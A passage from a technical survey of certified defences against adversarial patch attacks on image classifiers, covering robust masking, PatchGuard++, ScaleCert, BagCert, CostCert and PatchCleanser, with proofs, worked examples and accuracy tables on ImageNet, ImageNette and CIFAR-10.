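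The same limits can show that the correct class stays among the top few. The defender counts the wrong classes whose upper limit exceeds the correct class's lower limit. On ImageNet, with patches covering 2% of the pixels, certified accuracy is 26.0% for the top class and 52.9% for the top five.

### An example with six outputs

Suppose that a network has six outputs in a row, a patch can corrupt any two neighbours, and $T = 0$. On the clean image, the evidence is

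| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 21 |
| Wrong class | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The certification algorithm tries all five positions of the patch:

| Corrupted outputs | Correct class outside the patch | Correct class after masking | Upper limit for the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 14 | 5 | 3 |
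| 2 and 3 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 14 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 and 6 | 16 | 7 | 4 |

The attack that comes closest to succeeding covers positions 4 and 5, leaving the correct class with 3, 4, 5, 0, 0 and 2 points. Masking the strongest window, now positions 2 and 3, removes 9 points and leaves 5. The wrong class can keep at most the 4 points it has outside the patch. The correct class wins for this and every other patch position, so the image has a certificate.

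A plain sum fails on the same image. With the patch at positions 4 and 5, the correct class has 14 points left. If the attacker gives the wrong class 6 points at each corrupted output, the wrong class wins with $4 + 12 = 16$ points. Robust masking removes those 12 points, and the correct class wins 5 to 4.

The attacker might try to make the mask miss part of the corrupted evidence by giving the wrong class 5 points at position 4 and none at position 5. The strongest window is then at positions 3 and 4, with 6 points. Removing it also removes a clean point and leaves the wrong class with only 3.

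The published algorithm has a gap when $T > 0$, which the same example shows at $T = 0.7$. With the patch at positions 4 and 5, the correct class's strongest window holds 9 of its 14 points, or 64%. This is below the threshold, so the algorithm treats the class as keeping all 14. The wrong class's limit is $4/0.3 \approx 13.3$, which is less than 14, so the image passes, as it does with the patch at the other four positions.

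But the attacker can raise the correct class's score at position 4 to 30. The window at positions 3 and 4 then holds 35 of 44 points, so it is masked, leaving only 9. If the attacker also gives the wrong class 4.6 points at each corrupted output, that class's strongest window stays just below the threshold, so the wrong class keeps all 13.2 points and wins. Subtracting the correct class's strongest window even when its share is below $T$ would close the gap. The default $T = 0$ already does this, so the main results of Xiang and colleagues are unaffected.

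### Why false alarms do little harm

A threshold of 0 means that the defence masks part of every clean image. Xiang and colleagues measured the cost with BagNet-17 on ImageNette, against patches covering 2% of the pixels:

| Threshold $T$ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | False alarms on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 86.7% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 79.9% | 22.9% |
| 0.4 | 95.3% | 68.0% | 0.7% |
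| 0.6 | 95.5% | 38.7% | 0.05% |
| 0.8 | 95.5% | 6.2% | 0% |
| 1 | 95.5% | 0% | 0% |

The certified accuracies for values of $T$ between the two extremes may be too high because of the gap in the algorithm. Even so, $T = 0$ gives the highest certified accuracy, and its clean accuracy is only 0.5 percentage points lower than with no masking.

Clean accuracy is lowest at $T = 0.2$. On CIFAR-10 the dip is larger, with accuracy of about 84% at 0, 80.5% at 0.2 and 85.1% at 0.4. A likely reason is that an intermediate threshold treats the classes unequally. If the correct class's evidence is concentrated on the object, masking removes that class's strongest window but removes nothing from a rival class whose evidence is spread thinly over the image. With a threshold of 0, masking removes the strongest window from both.

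False alarms do little harm because the network rarely depends on any one block of outputs. Xiang and colleagues removed each 6-by-6 window in turn from BagNet-17's map, for all classes at once. Average accuracy fell from 95.9% to 95.8%. The network misclassified 4.1% of the images with nothing removed, and 7.3% for at least one window position. On average, removing a window changed the prediction at 0.4% of positions, or fewer than two of the 441 on the map.

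Robust masking is even gentler than this test, which removed the same window from every class. It removes each competing class's strongest window, which takes at least as much evidence from that class. CIFAR-10 images are more sensitive to masking. For at least one choice of 6-by-6 window, 27.0% were misclassified, compared with 14.6% when nothing was removed.

### Masks larger than necessary

The defender must choose the mask before knowing the size of the patch. A certificate against a large patch also covers a smaller one, but Xiang and colleagues obtain a stronger result when the mask is larger than the corrupted window. A larger mask that covers the whole window also covers some clean evidence for the wrong class. If the strongest such mask contains $k$ points of clean evidence, the upper limit falls from $t/(1-T)$ to $(t-k)/(1-T)$.

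The table gives certified accuracy for BagNet-17 on ImageNette. The window sizes follow from the formula for the corrupted window.

| Mask designed for | Window | Clean accuracy | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% patch | 5 × 5 | 95.2% | 89.0% | – | – |
| 2% patch | 6 × 6 | 95.0% | 88.2% | 86.7% | – |
| 3% patch | 7 × 7 | 94.8% | 87.1% | 85.3% | 83.0% |
| 4.5% patch | 8 × 8 | 94.6% | 86.0% | 84.1% | 81.8% |

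A mask designed for a patch 4.5 times as large as the real one reduces certified accuracy by 3 percentage points. Underestimating the patch's size is more serious because the lemma no longer holds.

### Training with a mask

BagNet learns to classify whole images, but a certificate requires it to be right when its best evidence is missing. Xiang and colleagues therefore add a second stage of training, which they call provable adversarial training. After ordinary training, they train the network for another 20 epochs (passes through the training set) with a 6-by-6 mask over the region that has the most evidence for the correct class. This imitates the certification algorithm and forces the network to find evidence elsewhere in the image. The table gives clean and certified accuracy with patches covering 2% of the pixels, or 2.4% on CIFAR-10:

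| Training of BagNet-17 | ImageNette | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% / 83.8% | 54.4% / 13.3% | 82.6% / 31.7% |
| With mask | 95.0% / 86.7% | 54.6% / 26.0% | 83.9% / 47.3% |

Clipped BagNet, which uses neither robust masking nor the extra training, certified 60.9% of ImageNette images in the same set of tests. Robust masking with ordinary training certified 83.8%, so most of the improvement on ImageNette comes from the masking. On ImageNet, Clipped BagNet certified 7.1%. Robust masking raised this to 13.3%, and the extra training nearly doubled it to 26.0%.

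The method does not suit a classifier that runs separately on each column of the image. Finding the strongest region requires the scores of all the columns, and computing them for every training image would take too long. The best kind of score also depends on the classifier. As with votes, switching from raw scores to confidences (softmax scores) raised the column classifier's certified accuracy on ImageNette to 79.9% but lowered BagNet-17's to 77.9%.

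### Clipping and voting as special cases

Xiang and colleagues point out that their procedure includes two earlier defences as special cases. When $T = 1$, it becomes Clipped BagNet if a tanh function replaces the first step, and de-randomised smoothing if votes are used as scores. At this setting the mask removes nothing and the lemma gives no limit, so both defences need a limit on each score.

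Masking can also help when the scores are votes. Suppose a patch can affect $k$ outputs. Without masking, the position-aware condition requires the correct class to lead by more than $k$ votes outside the corrupted window. With masking at $T = 0$, the rival class gains nothing from the corrupted votes, but the correct class loses the votes in its strongest remaining window. It loses at most $k$ votes this way, and often fewer, so masking certifies every image that the position-aware vote count does, and sometimes more.

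In practice the gain was small. On ImageNette, with patches covering 2% of the pixels, de-randomised smoothing certified 79.1% of images with its original proof, which ignores position, and 79.4% with robust masking of the same kind of votes. Masking mainly helps by making unlimited scores safe to use, which matters more for BagNet than for a classifier that already works well with votes.

### Raising an alarm instead of recovering the label

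All the certificates so far guarantee recovery, meaning the defence returns the correct label under every allowed patch. Detection is a weaker guarantee, under which the defence returns either the correct label or an alarm. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that detects an attack and returns control to the driver. Detection is less useful where nobody can take over, and an attacker who only wants to stop the system from working can succeed by triggering alarms.

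PatchGuard++, a detection method, starts with the feature map of BagNet-33. It masks one window of the map at a time and classifies the image from the rest. A 32-pixel patch requires an 8-by-8 window, which has 289 possible positions on the 24-by-24 map. If any of these masked predictions differs from the prediction from the full map and has a confidence above a threshold $\tau$, the defence raises an alarm. Otherwise it returns the prediction from the full map.

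To certify a clean image, the defender checks that every masked prediction is correct and has confidence above $\tau$. Under attack, at least one mask covers all the corrupted outputs. The rest of the map is the same as in the clean image, so the prediction under that mask is still correct and confident. If the patch has changed the unmasked prediction, the two disagree and the defence raises an alarm. If they agree, the returned label is correct.

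Detection is easier to certify than robust masking because the correct class must still be predicted after losing only one window. Robust masking requires this after losing two, since the location of the corrupted window is unknown. The table compares the two methods with patches covering 2% of the pixels. Each cell gives clean and certified accuracy, and the certificates for PatchGuard++ are for detection.

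| Defence | ImageNette | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Robust masking, BagNet-17 | 95.0% / 86.7% | 54.6% / 26.0% |
| PatchGuard++, $\tau = 0.8$ | 96.9% / 87.7% | 62.9% / 28.0% |
| PatchGuard++, $\tau = 0.5$ | 95.3% / 92.9% | 60.9% / 39.0% |

The introduction to the PatchGuard++ paper gives 92.2% instead of 92.9%. Lowering $\tau$ makes more masked predictions count, so more images can pass the check, but more clean images trigger false alarms, which reduce clean accuracy. With $\tau = 0.3$, PatchGuard++ certified 45.4% of ImageNet images, at a clean accuracy of 56.1%. Robust masking with the same network, BagNet-33, certified only 86.0% of ImageNette images, so the network's wider receptive field does not explain the higher certified accuracy of PatchGuard++.

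The check for whether masked predictions agree comes from Minority Reports, a 2020 defence by McCoyd and colleagues. It masks the image itself, so each mask requires a full pass through the network, while PatchGuard++ computes the features once and repeats only the final step. On CIFAR-10, the two defences certified similar shares of images at similar clean accuracy, but Minority Reports needed about 100 times as much computation. PatchCleanser later masked the image to recover the label. Princeton CITP's *Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning* explains that masking the image makes PatchCleanser compatible with any image classifier.

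### Masking with an ordinary ResNet

In *ScaleCert*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2021) also detect attacks by masking the image, but they use fewer masks. They start from the observation that a small patch has to produce strong activations in the network's first layer, or its effect fades in later layers. They took the 200 most active positions in the first layer of ResNet-50 and grouped neighbouring ones into clusters. About 75% of attacked images had only one cluster, while more than 75% of clean images had over three.

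ScaleCert keeps only the most active positions of the first layer, 10% to 20% of them in the main tests, and sets the rest to zero. Han and colleagues fine-tune the network to work with this reduced input. Because the first layer has a small receptive field, the defence can calculate which pixels affect the remaining positions. It needs to try only masks that overlap those pixels, since other masks would not change the prediction. Merging masks that largely overlap further reduces the number of masks to try.

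According to Han and colleagues, Minority Reports would need 36,481 passes and about 49 seconds per image for a patch covering 2% of the pixels. In their tests, ScaleCert needed 25 to 64 passes, and its fastest setting took 0.22 seconds. The merged masks are 58 to 77 pixels wide, while the patch is 32 pixels wide.

ScaleCert's proof is similar to that of PatchGuard++. On a certified clean image, the prediction stays correct under every mask. Under attack, some masks cover the whole patch, and the network reselects its most active positions from the masked image. These are the same positions it would select from the clean image with that mask, so the prediction is correct. Since each mask is wider than the patch, a block of neighbouring mask positions gives the correct label. ScaleCert raises an alarm when all the positions in such a block give the same label and it differs from the ordinary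 prediction. Scattered mask positions that change the prediction do not always trigger an alarm, which reduces false alarms on clean images.

Han and colleagues compared the two detection methods on ImageNet. Each cell gives clean and certified accuracy:

| Patch size | PatchGuard++ | ScaleCert |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61.8% / 36.3% | 62.8% / 60.4% |
| 2% | 61.6% / 33.9% | 58.5% / 55.4% |
| 3% | 61.5% / 31.1% | 56.4% / 52.8% |

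With 2% patches, ScaleCert's certified accuracy is 21.5 percentage points higher than PatchGuard++'s. This overstates ScaleCert's advantage, because PatchGuard++ can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy by lowering $\tau$. At $\tau = 0.3$, its certified accuracy was 45.4%, which reduces the difference to 10 points, although ScaleCert still has higher clean accuracy.

ScaleCert's high certified accuracy depends on choosing an early layer. With 2% patches and 10% of positions kept, it certified 51.8% of images when Han and colleagues reduced the first layer, 42.4% with the second and 49.4% with the third. A later layer has a larger receptive field, so more of the image affects the positions that remain. The second layer did worst, probably because the pooling step just before it had discarded information.

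The first-layer activations also make patches harder to hide. When Han and colleagues trained patches to keep these activations low, a separate detector that looks for dense clusters found only 82.1% of them, but the attack succeeded in just 7.9% of cases. This result covers one kind of attack, and the certificate does not depend on it.

ScaleCert can also try to recover the label by covering the region where it detected the patch and classifying the image again. Han and colleagues tested this on 10,000 images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. Randomly placed patches covering 5% of the pixels reduced accuracy to 14.0%, and covering the detected regions raised it to 85.8%. This recovery is not certified, so a patch designed to mislead the search for its location might reduce accuracy further.

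## What the restriction costs in accuracy

With a wider receptive field, each local output depends on more of the object, so it identifies the class more often and by a clearer margin. But a patch also reaches more of the outputs, and the proof has to count all of these as lost.

For votes, one inequality contains both effects. Let $\mu$ be the correct class's average lead per output over its closest rival, and $\rho$ the share of outputs that a patch can reach. The coarse condition, a total lead of more than $2k$ votes, then becomes

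$$\mu > 2\rho, \qquad \rho \approx \left(\frac{p+r-1}{n}\right)^2$$

for a patch $p$ pixels wide, a field $r$ pixels wide and an image $n$ pixels wide. The approximation suits networks that pad the image border, as BagCert does. With a 39-pixel patch (3% of the area) on a 224-pixel image, $\rho$ is 6% for a 17-pixel field, 10% for 33 pixels and 21% for 65. At about 120 pixels it reaches one half. Beyond that width no image can earn a certificate, even if every output votes for the correct class, because $\mu$ cannot exceed 1. No formula gives $\mu$, which depends on the images and the training, so only experiments can find the best width.

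### Three field widths on the same images

Xiang and colleagues applied robust masking to BagNets of three widths. On ImageNette, the results were as follows, with clean accuracy measured using the mask for a 3% patch:

| Network | Outputs a 3% patch can reach | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 81 of 576 (14.1%) | 96.3% | 88.9% | 86.0% | 82.1% |
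| BagNet-17 | 49 of 676 (7.2%) | 94.8% | 89.0% | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 36 of 729 (4.9%) | 91.5% | 85.5% | 82.8% | 79.8% |

Reducing the receptive field from 33 to 17 pixels halves the share of outputs that a patch can reach. Clean accuracy falls by 1.5 percentage points, and certified accuracy against 3% patches rises by 0.9. Reducing it from 17 to 9 pixels lowers both accuracies by more than 3 points. The patch reaches fewer outputs, but the remaining outputs are so much less informative that the gap between clean and certified accuracy hardly changes.

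BagNet-17's advantage over BagNet-33 is small: 0.9 points, or about 35 of ImageNette's 3,925 validation images, with no repeated training runs. The comparison may also slightly favour BagNet-17, because the second training stage used a 6-by-6 mask for every network. That matches BagNet-17's corrupted window for a 2% patch, but BagNet-33's window is 8 by 8. A defender who cares more about accuracy on unattacked images could reasonably choose the wider receptive field of BagNet-33.

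On CIFAR-10, the best width depends on the patch. Here clean accuracy is for the mask that fits the smallest patch:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified, 0.4% patch | Certified, 2.4% patch | Certified, 6.2% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 89.8% | 61.0% | 42.7% | 20.6% |
| BagNet-17 | 84.5% | 63.8% | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| BagNet-9 | 75.7% | 62.4% | 51.7% | 37.5% |

The largest patch is 8 by 8 pixels, or 48 by 48 after Xiang and colleagues enlarge the image. It affects 100 of BagNet-33's 400 outputs, and the mask may remove another 100 from the correct class. For BagNet-9, the patch and mask together affect at most 98 of 529 outputs. This explains why BagNet-9, which has the narrowest receptive field, certifies the most images against large patches, although its clean accuracy is about 13 points lower than BagNet-33's.

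On CIFAR-10, Metzen and Yatsura trained BagCert with fields from 5 to 13 pixels wide and margins from 0.25 to 1, which correspond to maximum windows of 128 to 512 of the 1,024 outputs. Their strongest network, with a 7-pixel field and a margin of 0.5, came close to the best certified accuracy at every size of square patch they tested. BagNet's best field width, however, changed with the patch size. This difference may arise because BagCert's loss covers a range of window sizes, while the BagNets were trained with a single mask size.

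The receptive field that gives the highest certified accuracy may be somewhat narrower than the one that best resists real attacks. Under Metzen and Yatsura's attack, the accuracy of the BagCert networks closely followed their clean accuracy but not their certified accuracy.

### From ten classes to a thousand

The accuracy loss in BagNet's original ImageNet results looks small because a prediction counts as correct if the true class is among the top five. By this measure, Brendel and Bethge report 80.5% for 17-pixel receptive fields and 87.6% for 33-pixel fields, compared with up to 75% for older bag-of-features models. When only the top prediction counts, BagNet-17 reaches 56.5%, compared with 76.1% for ResNet-50.

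The loss is much smaller on datasets with few classes. Xiang and colleagues also tested robust masking on a set of cat and dog pictures and a set of five kinds of flower. The table gives results for BagNet-17 with patches covering 2% of the image:

| Dataset | Classes | ResNet-50, no defence | Clean accuracy with defence | Certified accuracy | Certified share of correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
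| Cats and dogs | 2 | 98.4% | 97.5% | 91.4% | 94% |
| Flowers | 5 | 94.5% | 91.4% | 83.5% | 91% |
| ImageNette | 10 | 99.6% | 95.0% | 86.7% | 91% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 76.1% | 54.6% | 26.0% | 48% |

ImageNette's ten classes include a fish, a church, a golf ball and a parachute, which differ in colour and texture as well as shape. A small square from an object in one class is often enough to rule out the other nine. On ImageNet, a square that contains a beak rules out most classes but still leaves many birds. Brendel and Bethge found that BagNet recognises flamingos by their beaks and easily confuses them with storks.

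A certificate is also harder to obtain on ImageNet, because the correct class must stay ahead of 999 other classes instead of nine. Certified accuracy rises from 26.0% to 43.8% when the correct class only has to stay in the top two. For the additional images, nearly 18% of the total, at most one other class at a time could overtake the correct one.

Percentage points understate the loss of accuracy on easy datasets. Restricting the receptive field raises the share of misclassified clean images more than tenfold on ImageNette, from 0.4% to 5.0%, and nearly doubles it on ImageNet, from 23.9% to 45.4%. Accuracy on ImageNette stays high despite the larger relative increase because ResNet-50 makes so few mistakes there to begin with.

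The number of classes is not the only factor. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* tested a transformer on image columns, with patches covering 2.4% of the image. It certified 40.7% of images on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, but 30.1% on a German traffic sign dataset with 43 classes. Clean accuracy was about 73% on both. Many traffic signs share a shape and colours and differ only in the symbol in the middle, so a column near the edge may fit several of them equally well.

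### Why BagNet does worse on CIFAR-10

BagNet-17 is 11.6 points less accurate than ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 but only 3.7 points less accurate on ImageNette, although both datasets have ten classes. The main difference between the datasets is resolution. The CIFAR-10 images are enlarged to 192 pixels, which adds no detail, so a 17-pixel field is just under three original pixels across. Because interpolation blends in neighbouring pixels, each output depends on a square six or seven original pixels wide, but mostly on its middle.

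On both datasets the receptive field spans 8% or 9% of the image's width. On ImageNette a field of that size can show an eye or the edge of a wheel in some detail, while on CIFAR-10 it shows a few blurred spots of colour. The patch also affects a somewhat larger share of the outputs on CIFAR-10, so the classifier has weaker evidence there and loses more of it.

Columns preserve more of a small picture because each one spans the full height of the image. With robust masking, column classifiers certified 57.7% of CIFAR-10 images against 5-by-5 patches, compared with 47.3% for BagNet-17. On ImageNet, BagNet-17 did better, certifying 26.0% of images compared with 15.7% for columns. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the better choice depends on the dataset.

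### What a sum of local scores cannot express

Even with sharp images, these networks cannot use all the information. BagNet's total score for class $c$ is $\sum_i g_c(z_i)$, where $g_c(z_i)$ is the score that piece $z_i$ gives the class. Rearranging the pieces does not change the total, so the network cannot use the arrangement of parts that lie further apart than one receptive field.

A network that adds up evidence from small pieces of an image also cannot use most relations between distant parts. Suppose the task is to tell whether two distant objects have the same colour, red or blue. Let $d(z)$ be the amount by which a piece showing colour $z$ favours the answer "same". To classify a red pair and a blue pair correctly, the network needs $2d(\text{red}) > 0$ and $2d(\text{blue}) > 0$. To classify a mixed pair correctly, it needs $d(\text{red}) + d(\text{blue}) < 0$, which contradicts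 the other two conditions. Training cannot solve this task, and neither can clipping or voting, because they only change the function $d$.

Column classifiers can use more spatial information because each column contains the full vertical arrangement of whatever it crosses, and its position in the frame can affect its vote. They still combine evidence from different columns only by adding it.

Brendel and Bethge looked at the image patches that scored highest for each class. The keys of a typewriter often counted as evidence for a handheld computer. BagNet recognised a bridegroom mainly by the transition from suit to neck, which many other classes also contain. In both cases the local evidence is reasonable, and a network could correct the mistake only by using the rest of the picture.

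BagNet's accuracy is surprisingly high given how much information is missing. Brendel and Bethge explain this by arguing that ordinary networks rely less on global shape than people do. They generated scrambled versions of ImageNet pictures that preserve local textures but destroy overall shapes. People find many of these hard to recognise, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. VGG-16's class scores also correlate with BagNet's, at 0.70 for BagNet-9, 0.79 for BagNet-17 and 0.88 for BagNet-33.

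Brendel and Bethge blanked out the 8-by-8 squares that BagNet rated most important and measured how far the probability of the leading class fell in other networks. The probability fell faster than when they used several standard methods to choose the squares, even though those methods had full access to the network being tested. Ordinary networks therefore depend on much of the same local evidence as BagNet.

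The scrambling test covers only an older design, because the method does not work on ResNet or DenseNet. Deeper and more accurate networks resemble BagNet less, since they combine distant parts of the image more strongly and lost less when the squares were blank. Some of their extra accuracy probably comes from relations between distant parts that BagNet cannot represent. ImageNet may be a lenient test, since many of its classes have a typical texture or background. A small-field network would probably lose more accuracy on a task where the classes share their parts and differ only in arrangement.

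### The defences side by side

The table compares defences that restrict what each local output depends on, and also includes interval bound propagation, the layer-by-layer method of Chiang and colleagues. All patches are square, which favours column-based defences. They cover about 2% of an ImageNet image or 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image.

| Dataset | Defence | Input width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
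|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | None, ResNet-50 | 224 | 76.1% | – |
| ImageNet | None, BagNet-17 | 224 | 56.5% | – |
| ImageNet | Clipped BagNet | 224 | 49.5% | 7.1% |
| ImageNet | De-randomised smoothing, ResNet-50 on columns | 299 | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| ImageNet | PatchGuard, ResNet-50 on columns | 299 | 43.6% | 15.7% |
| ImageNet | BagCert, 17-pixel field | 224 | plotted only | 22.9% |
| ImageNet | PatchGuard, BagNet-17 | 224 | 54.6% | 26.0% |
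| ImageNet | Votes of ViT-B on columns | 224 | 70.3% | 41.0% |
| ImageNet | PatchGuard, ViT-B on columns | 224 | 68.9% | 43.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | None, ResNet-50 | 192 | 97.0% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | None, BagNet-17 | 192 | 85.4% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Interval bound propagation | 32 | 47.8% | 30.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Clipped BagNet | 192 | 84.2% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | PatchGuard, BagNet-17 | 192 | 83.9% | 47.3% |
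| CIFAR-10 | De-randomised smoothing, ResNet-18 on columns | 32 | 83.9% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | PatchGuard, ResNet-18 on columns | 32 | 84.6% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | BagCert, 7-pixel field | 32 | 86% | 60% |

The ViT-B rows come from *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, the BagCert rows from Metzen and Yatsura, and the rest from Xiang and colleagues. Interval bound propagation has no ImageNet row because it requires too much computation at that resolution.

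On ImageNet, the two transformer rows have much better results than the others. The transformers of Salman and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues did about as well, certifying 38% and 41% of images. But the ViT-B in the table started from weights pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger labelled dataset. Its lead over BagNet-17 therefore combines the effects of architecture, column shape and training data, and the table does not show how much each contributes.

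BagCert's certified accuracy on ImageNet, 22.9%, is below the published PatchGuard's 26.0% for the same patch and image size, although Metzen and Yatsura write that BagCert surpasses all earlier methods. They took the figures for other methods from those methods' papers, and they cite PatchGuard under the title of its first preprint, from May 2020, which Xiang and colleagues later revised and renamed. BagCert may have been ahead at the time if that first version lacked the second training stage, without which PatchGuard's certified accuracy is only 13.3%.

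The figures for Clipped BagNet also vary between papers. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* quotes 62.0% clean accuracy and 83.6% top-five clean accuracy from the original Clipped BagNet paper. BagNet-17 reaches only 80.5% top-five accuracy without clipping, so the original experiments probably used a wider receptive field.

### Allowing several guesses

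A shopping app that identifies a product from a photograph can show the user several candidates, so a guarantee for a short list may be enough. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* measured how many labels such a list needs. The paper used ViT-B on 19-pixel columns and compared CostCert, its own method of adding up the attacker's costs, with separate checks against each rival. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet for a 32-pixel patch:

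| Length of list | BagNet-17, masking | ViT-B, separate checks | ViT-B, masking | ViT-B, CostCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0% | 41.0% | 43.5% | 41.0% |
| 2 | 43.8% | 47.2% | 52.5% | 52.8% |
| 3 | 48.7% | 49.8% | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| 4 | 51.3% | 51.2% | 60.0% | 63.6% |
| 5 | 52.9% | 52.1% | 62.2% | 66.4% |

Masking gives slightly higher certified accuracy than CostCert for a single label. For five labels, CostCert's certified accuracy is 14.3 points higher than that of separate checks using the same votes. CostCert also leaves clean accuracy unchanged, at 87.7% for five labels, while masking lowers it to 85.1%. On the traffic signs, with patches covering 2.4% of the image, certified accuracy for five labels was 48.1% with separate checks, 58.4% with masking and 66.8% with CostCert.

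The paper also recorded the shortest list that each method could guarantee for each image. Against 16-pixel patches, these lists averaged 199 labels with masking and 333 with separate checks alone. These averages are a poor guide to the typical image, because an image with no useful guarantee counts as 1,000, the total number of classes. If a fifth of the images had no useful guarantee, they alone would add 200 to the average.

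Medians are more informative, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. The text gives a median of 1 for both methods at 32 pixels, which would require at least half the images to have a guarantee for a single label. But the certified accuracies in the table imply a median of 2 with masking and 4 without.

With patches 96 pixels wide, both older methods fail on every image, including 2,365 for which all 224 columns vote correctly. On those images, the patch touches $96 + 19 - 1 = 114$ columns and leaves the correct class with 110 certain votes. In a separate check, any of the 999 rivals could receive all 114 corrupted votes and overtake the correct class. Masking does not help, because the mask is as wide as the corrupted window and can remove the remaining 110 votes.

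CostCert counts the 114 votes only once. Those votes are enough to put one rival ahead, but the attacker would need $2 \times 110 = 220$ to bring two rivals level with the correct class. The correct class therefore stays in the top two for all 2,365 images.

For less clear images, a larger patch means a longer list of top labels is needed to guarantee that the correct one is included. For one picture of a marmot, all three methods guarantee that the correct label ranks first against a 16-pixel patch. At 48 pixels, CostCert guarantees that it ranks in the top four and masking guarantees the top seven, while the separate checks guarantee nothing. At 80 pixels, only CostCert still gives a useful guarantee, that the label is in the top eleven.

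### Separating the architecture from the proof

The distance between an undefended ResNet-50 and a certified BagNet-17 consists of several losses, which the results of Xiang and colleagues make it possible to estimate. The table gives them in percentage points, for patches covering 2% of the pixels, or 2.4% on CIFAR-10:

| Step | ImageNette | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From ResNet-50 to BagNet-17 | 3.7 | 19.6 | 11.6 |
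| From plain averaging to robust masking | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| From clean to certified accuracy | 8.3 | 28.6 | 36.6 |
| Total | 12.9 | 50.1 | 49.7 |

The first row gives the accuracy lost directly to the small receptive field. This loss occurs even without an attack, and a better proof cannot reduce it. The values in the second row are small on all three datasets.

The loss in the last row is the largest, and it is the hardest to interpret because it includes both images that a patch could make the network misclassify and images that are safe but lack a proof. Some of the loss depends on training, as the gain from PatchGuard's second training stage shows.

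Some of the loss in accuracy comes from the proof. Changing only the condition raised BagCert's certified accuracy on ImageNet by 4 points, and CostCert's gain for lists of five labels was more than three times as large. For a single label, a better way of counting the votes cannot help much more. If an attacker could set every vote in the window at will, the position-aware condition would identify exactly which images are safe, apart from ties. The proof still underestimates robustness only because it assumes that attackers have this much control.

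A comparison on CIFAR-10 suggests how much training and aggregation matter when the receptive field stays about the same size. BagNet-17 runs on enlarged images, so its field corresponds to six or seven original pixels, and the best BagCert network has a field of seven. Clean accuracy is similar, at 83.9% for BagNet-17 and 86% for BagCert, but BagCert certifies 60% of the images and BagNet-17 with masking only 47.3%. The networks also differ in how they were trained. BagCert trained for 350 epochs on the original images, while BagNet-17 started from ImageNet weights and trained on CIFAR-10 for about 40. Even so, the small field cannot account for the 13-point difference in certified accuracy.

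Finally, no defence can certify an image if the patch could hide the object. Xiang and colleagues placed a 96-pixel block on five ImageNette pictures and found it could cover the whole object, making the class almost impossible to recognise. With a mask for patches of that size, their defence still classified 91.1% of clean images correctly, but certified only about half. Occlusion matters less with 2% patches, though they can still hide a small object in a large scene.

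## Combining small and large receptive fields

Input-masking defences cover parts of the image in turn, which lets the classifier keep its large receptive field. At least one of the resulting predictions depends only on clean pixels, but which one is not known in advance because the patch could be anywhere. PatchCleanser identifies it with a second round of masks.

### Double masking

PatchCleanser starts with a set of masks in which at least one mask fully covers any allowed patch. Along one axis, masks that start $s$ pixels apart must be at least $m = p + s - 1$ pixels wide to cover every patch of width $p$. An image $n$ pixels wide then needs

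$$\left\lceil \frac{n-m}{s} \right\rceil + 1$$

positions per axis. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, masks 64 pixels wide and 33 pixels apart give six positions per axis, or 36 masks in total.

The defence then predicts in up to three steps, as Xiang and colleagues set out in *PATCHCURE*:

1. Classify the image under each mask. If all the predictions agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose prediction differs from the majority. Keep it in place and add every mask in the set as a second one. If no second mask changes the prediction, return it.
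3. If no mask passes the second step, return the majority label from the first.

The defence certifies an image if the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every pair of masks. To see why this is enough, let $m^*$ be a mask that covers the patch. Under $m^*$, the attacked and clean images are identical, so the prediction is correct and stays correct whatever second mask the defence adds. If all first-round predictions agree, they match the prediction under $m^*$, so the returned label is correct.

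If the masked predictions disagree, no mask with a wrong label can pass the second step, because adding $m^*$ restores the correct label. When the majority is wrong, $m^*$ is in the minority and passes, so the defence returns the correct label. When the majority is correct, every dissenting mask has a wrong label and fails, so the third step returns the majority label. The proof does not depend on limiting receptive fields or local scores, because $m^*$ removes the patch's pixels before the classifier uses them.

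### Accuracy and computation

With 36 masks, an image needs 36 passes through the classifier if all the first-round predictions agree. Each mask whose prediction differs from the majority can add nearly 36 more, so the worst-case number of passes grows with the square of the number of masks. Xiang and colleagues calculate that PatchCleanser performs, on average, about 68 times as much computation as a single pass through ViT-B. On their graphics card, it processed 2.1 images per second, compared with 191.7 for the undefended network.

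Using fewer masks saves time, but each mask must be larger. With three positions per axis instead of six, the masks in the example would be 96 pixels wide, and two of them could hide 37% of the image instead of 16%. Xiang and colleagues tested a faster setting in which PatchCleanser processed 12.5 images per second, but its certified accuracy against 2% patches fell from 61.1% to 55.1%.

The loss of clean accuracy is small in both settings. ViT-B classified 83.7% of ImageNet images correctly without a defence, 82.5% with the slower setting and 82.0% with the faster one. Other tests, in *CertMask*, give similar results for three kinds of classifier:

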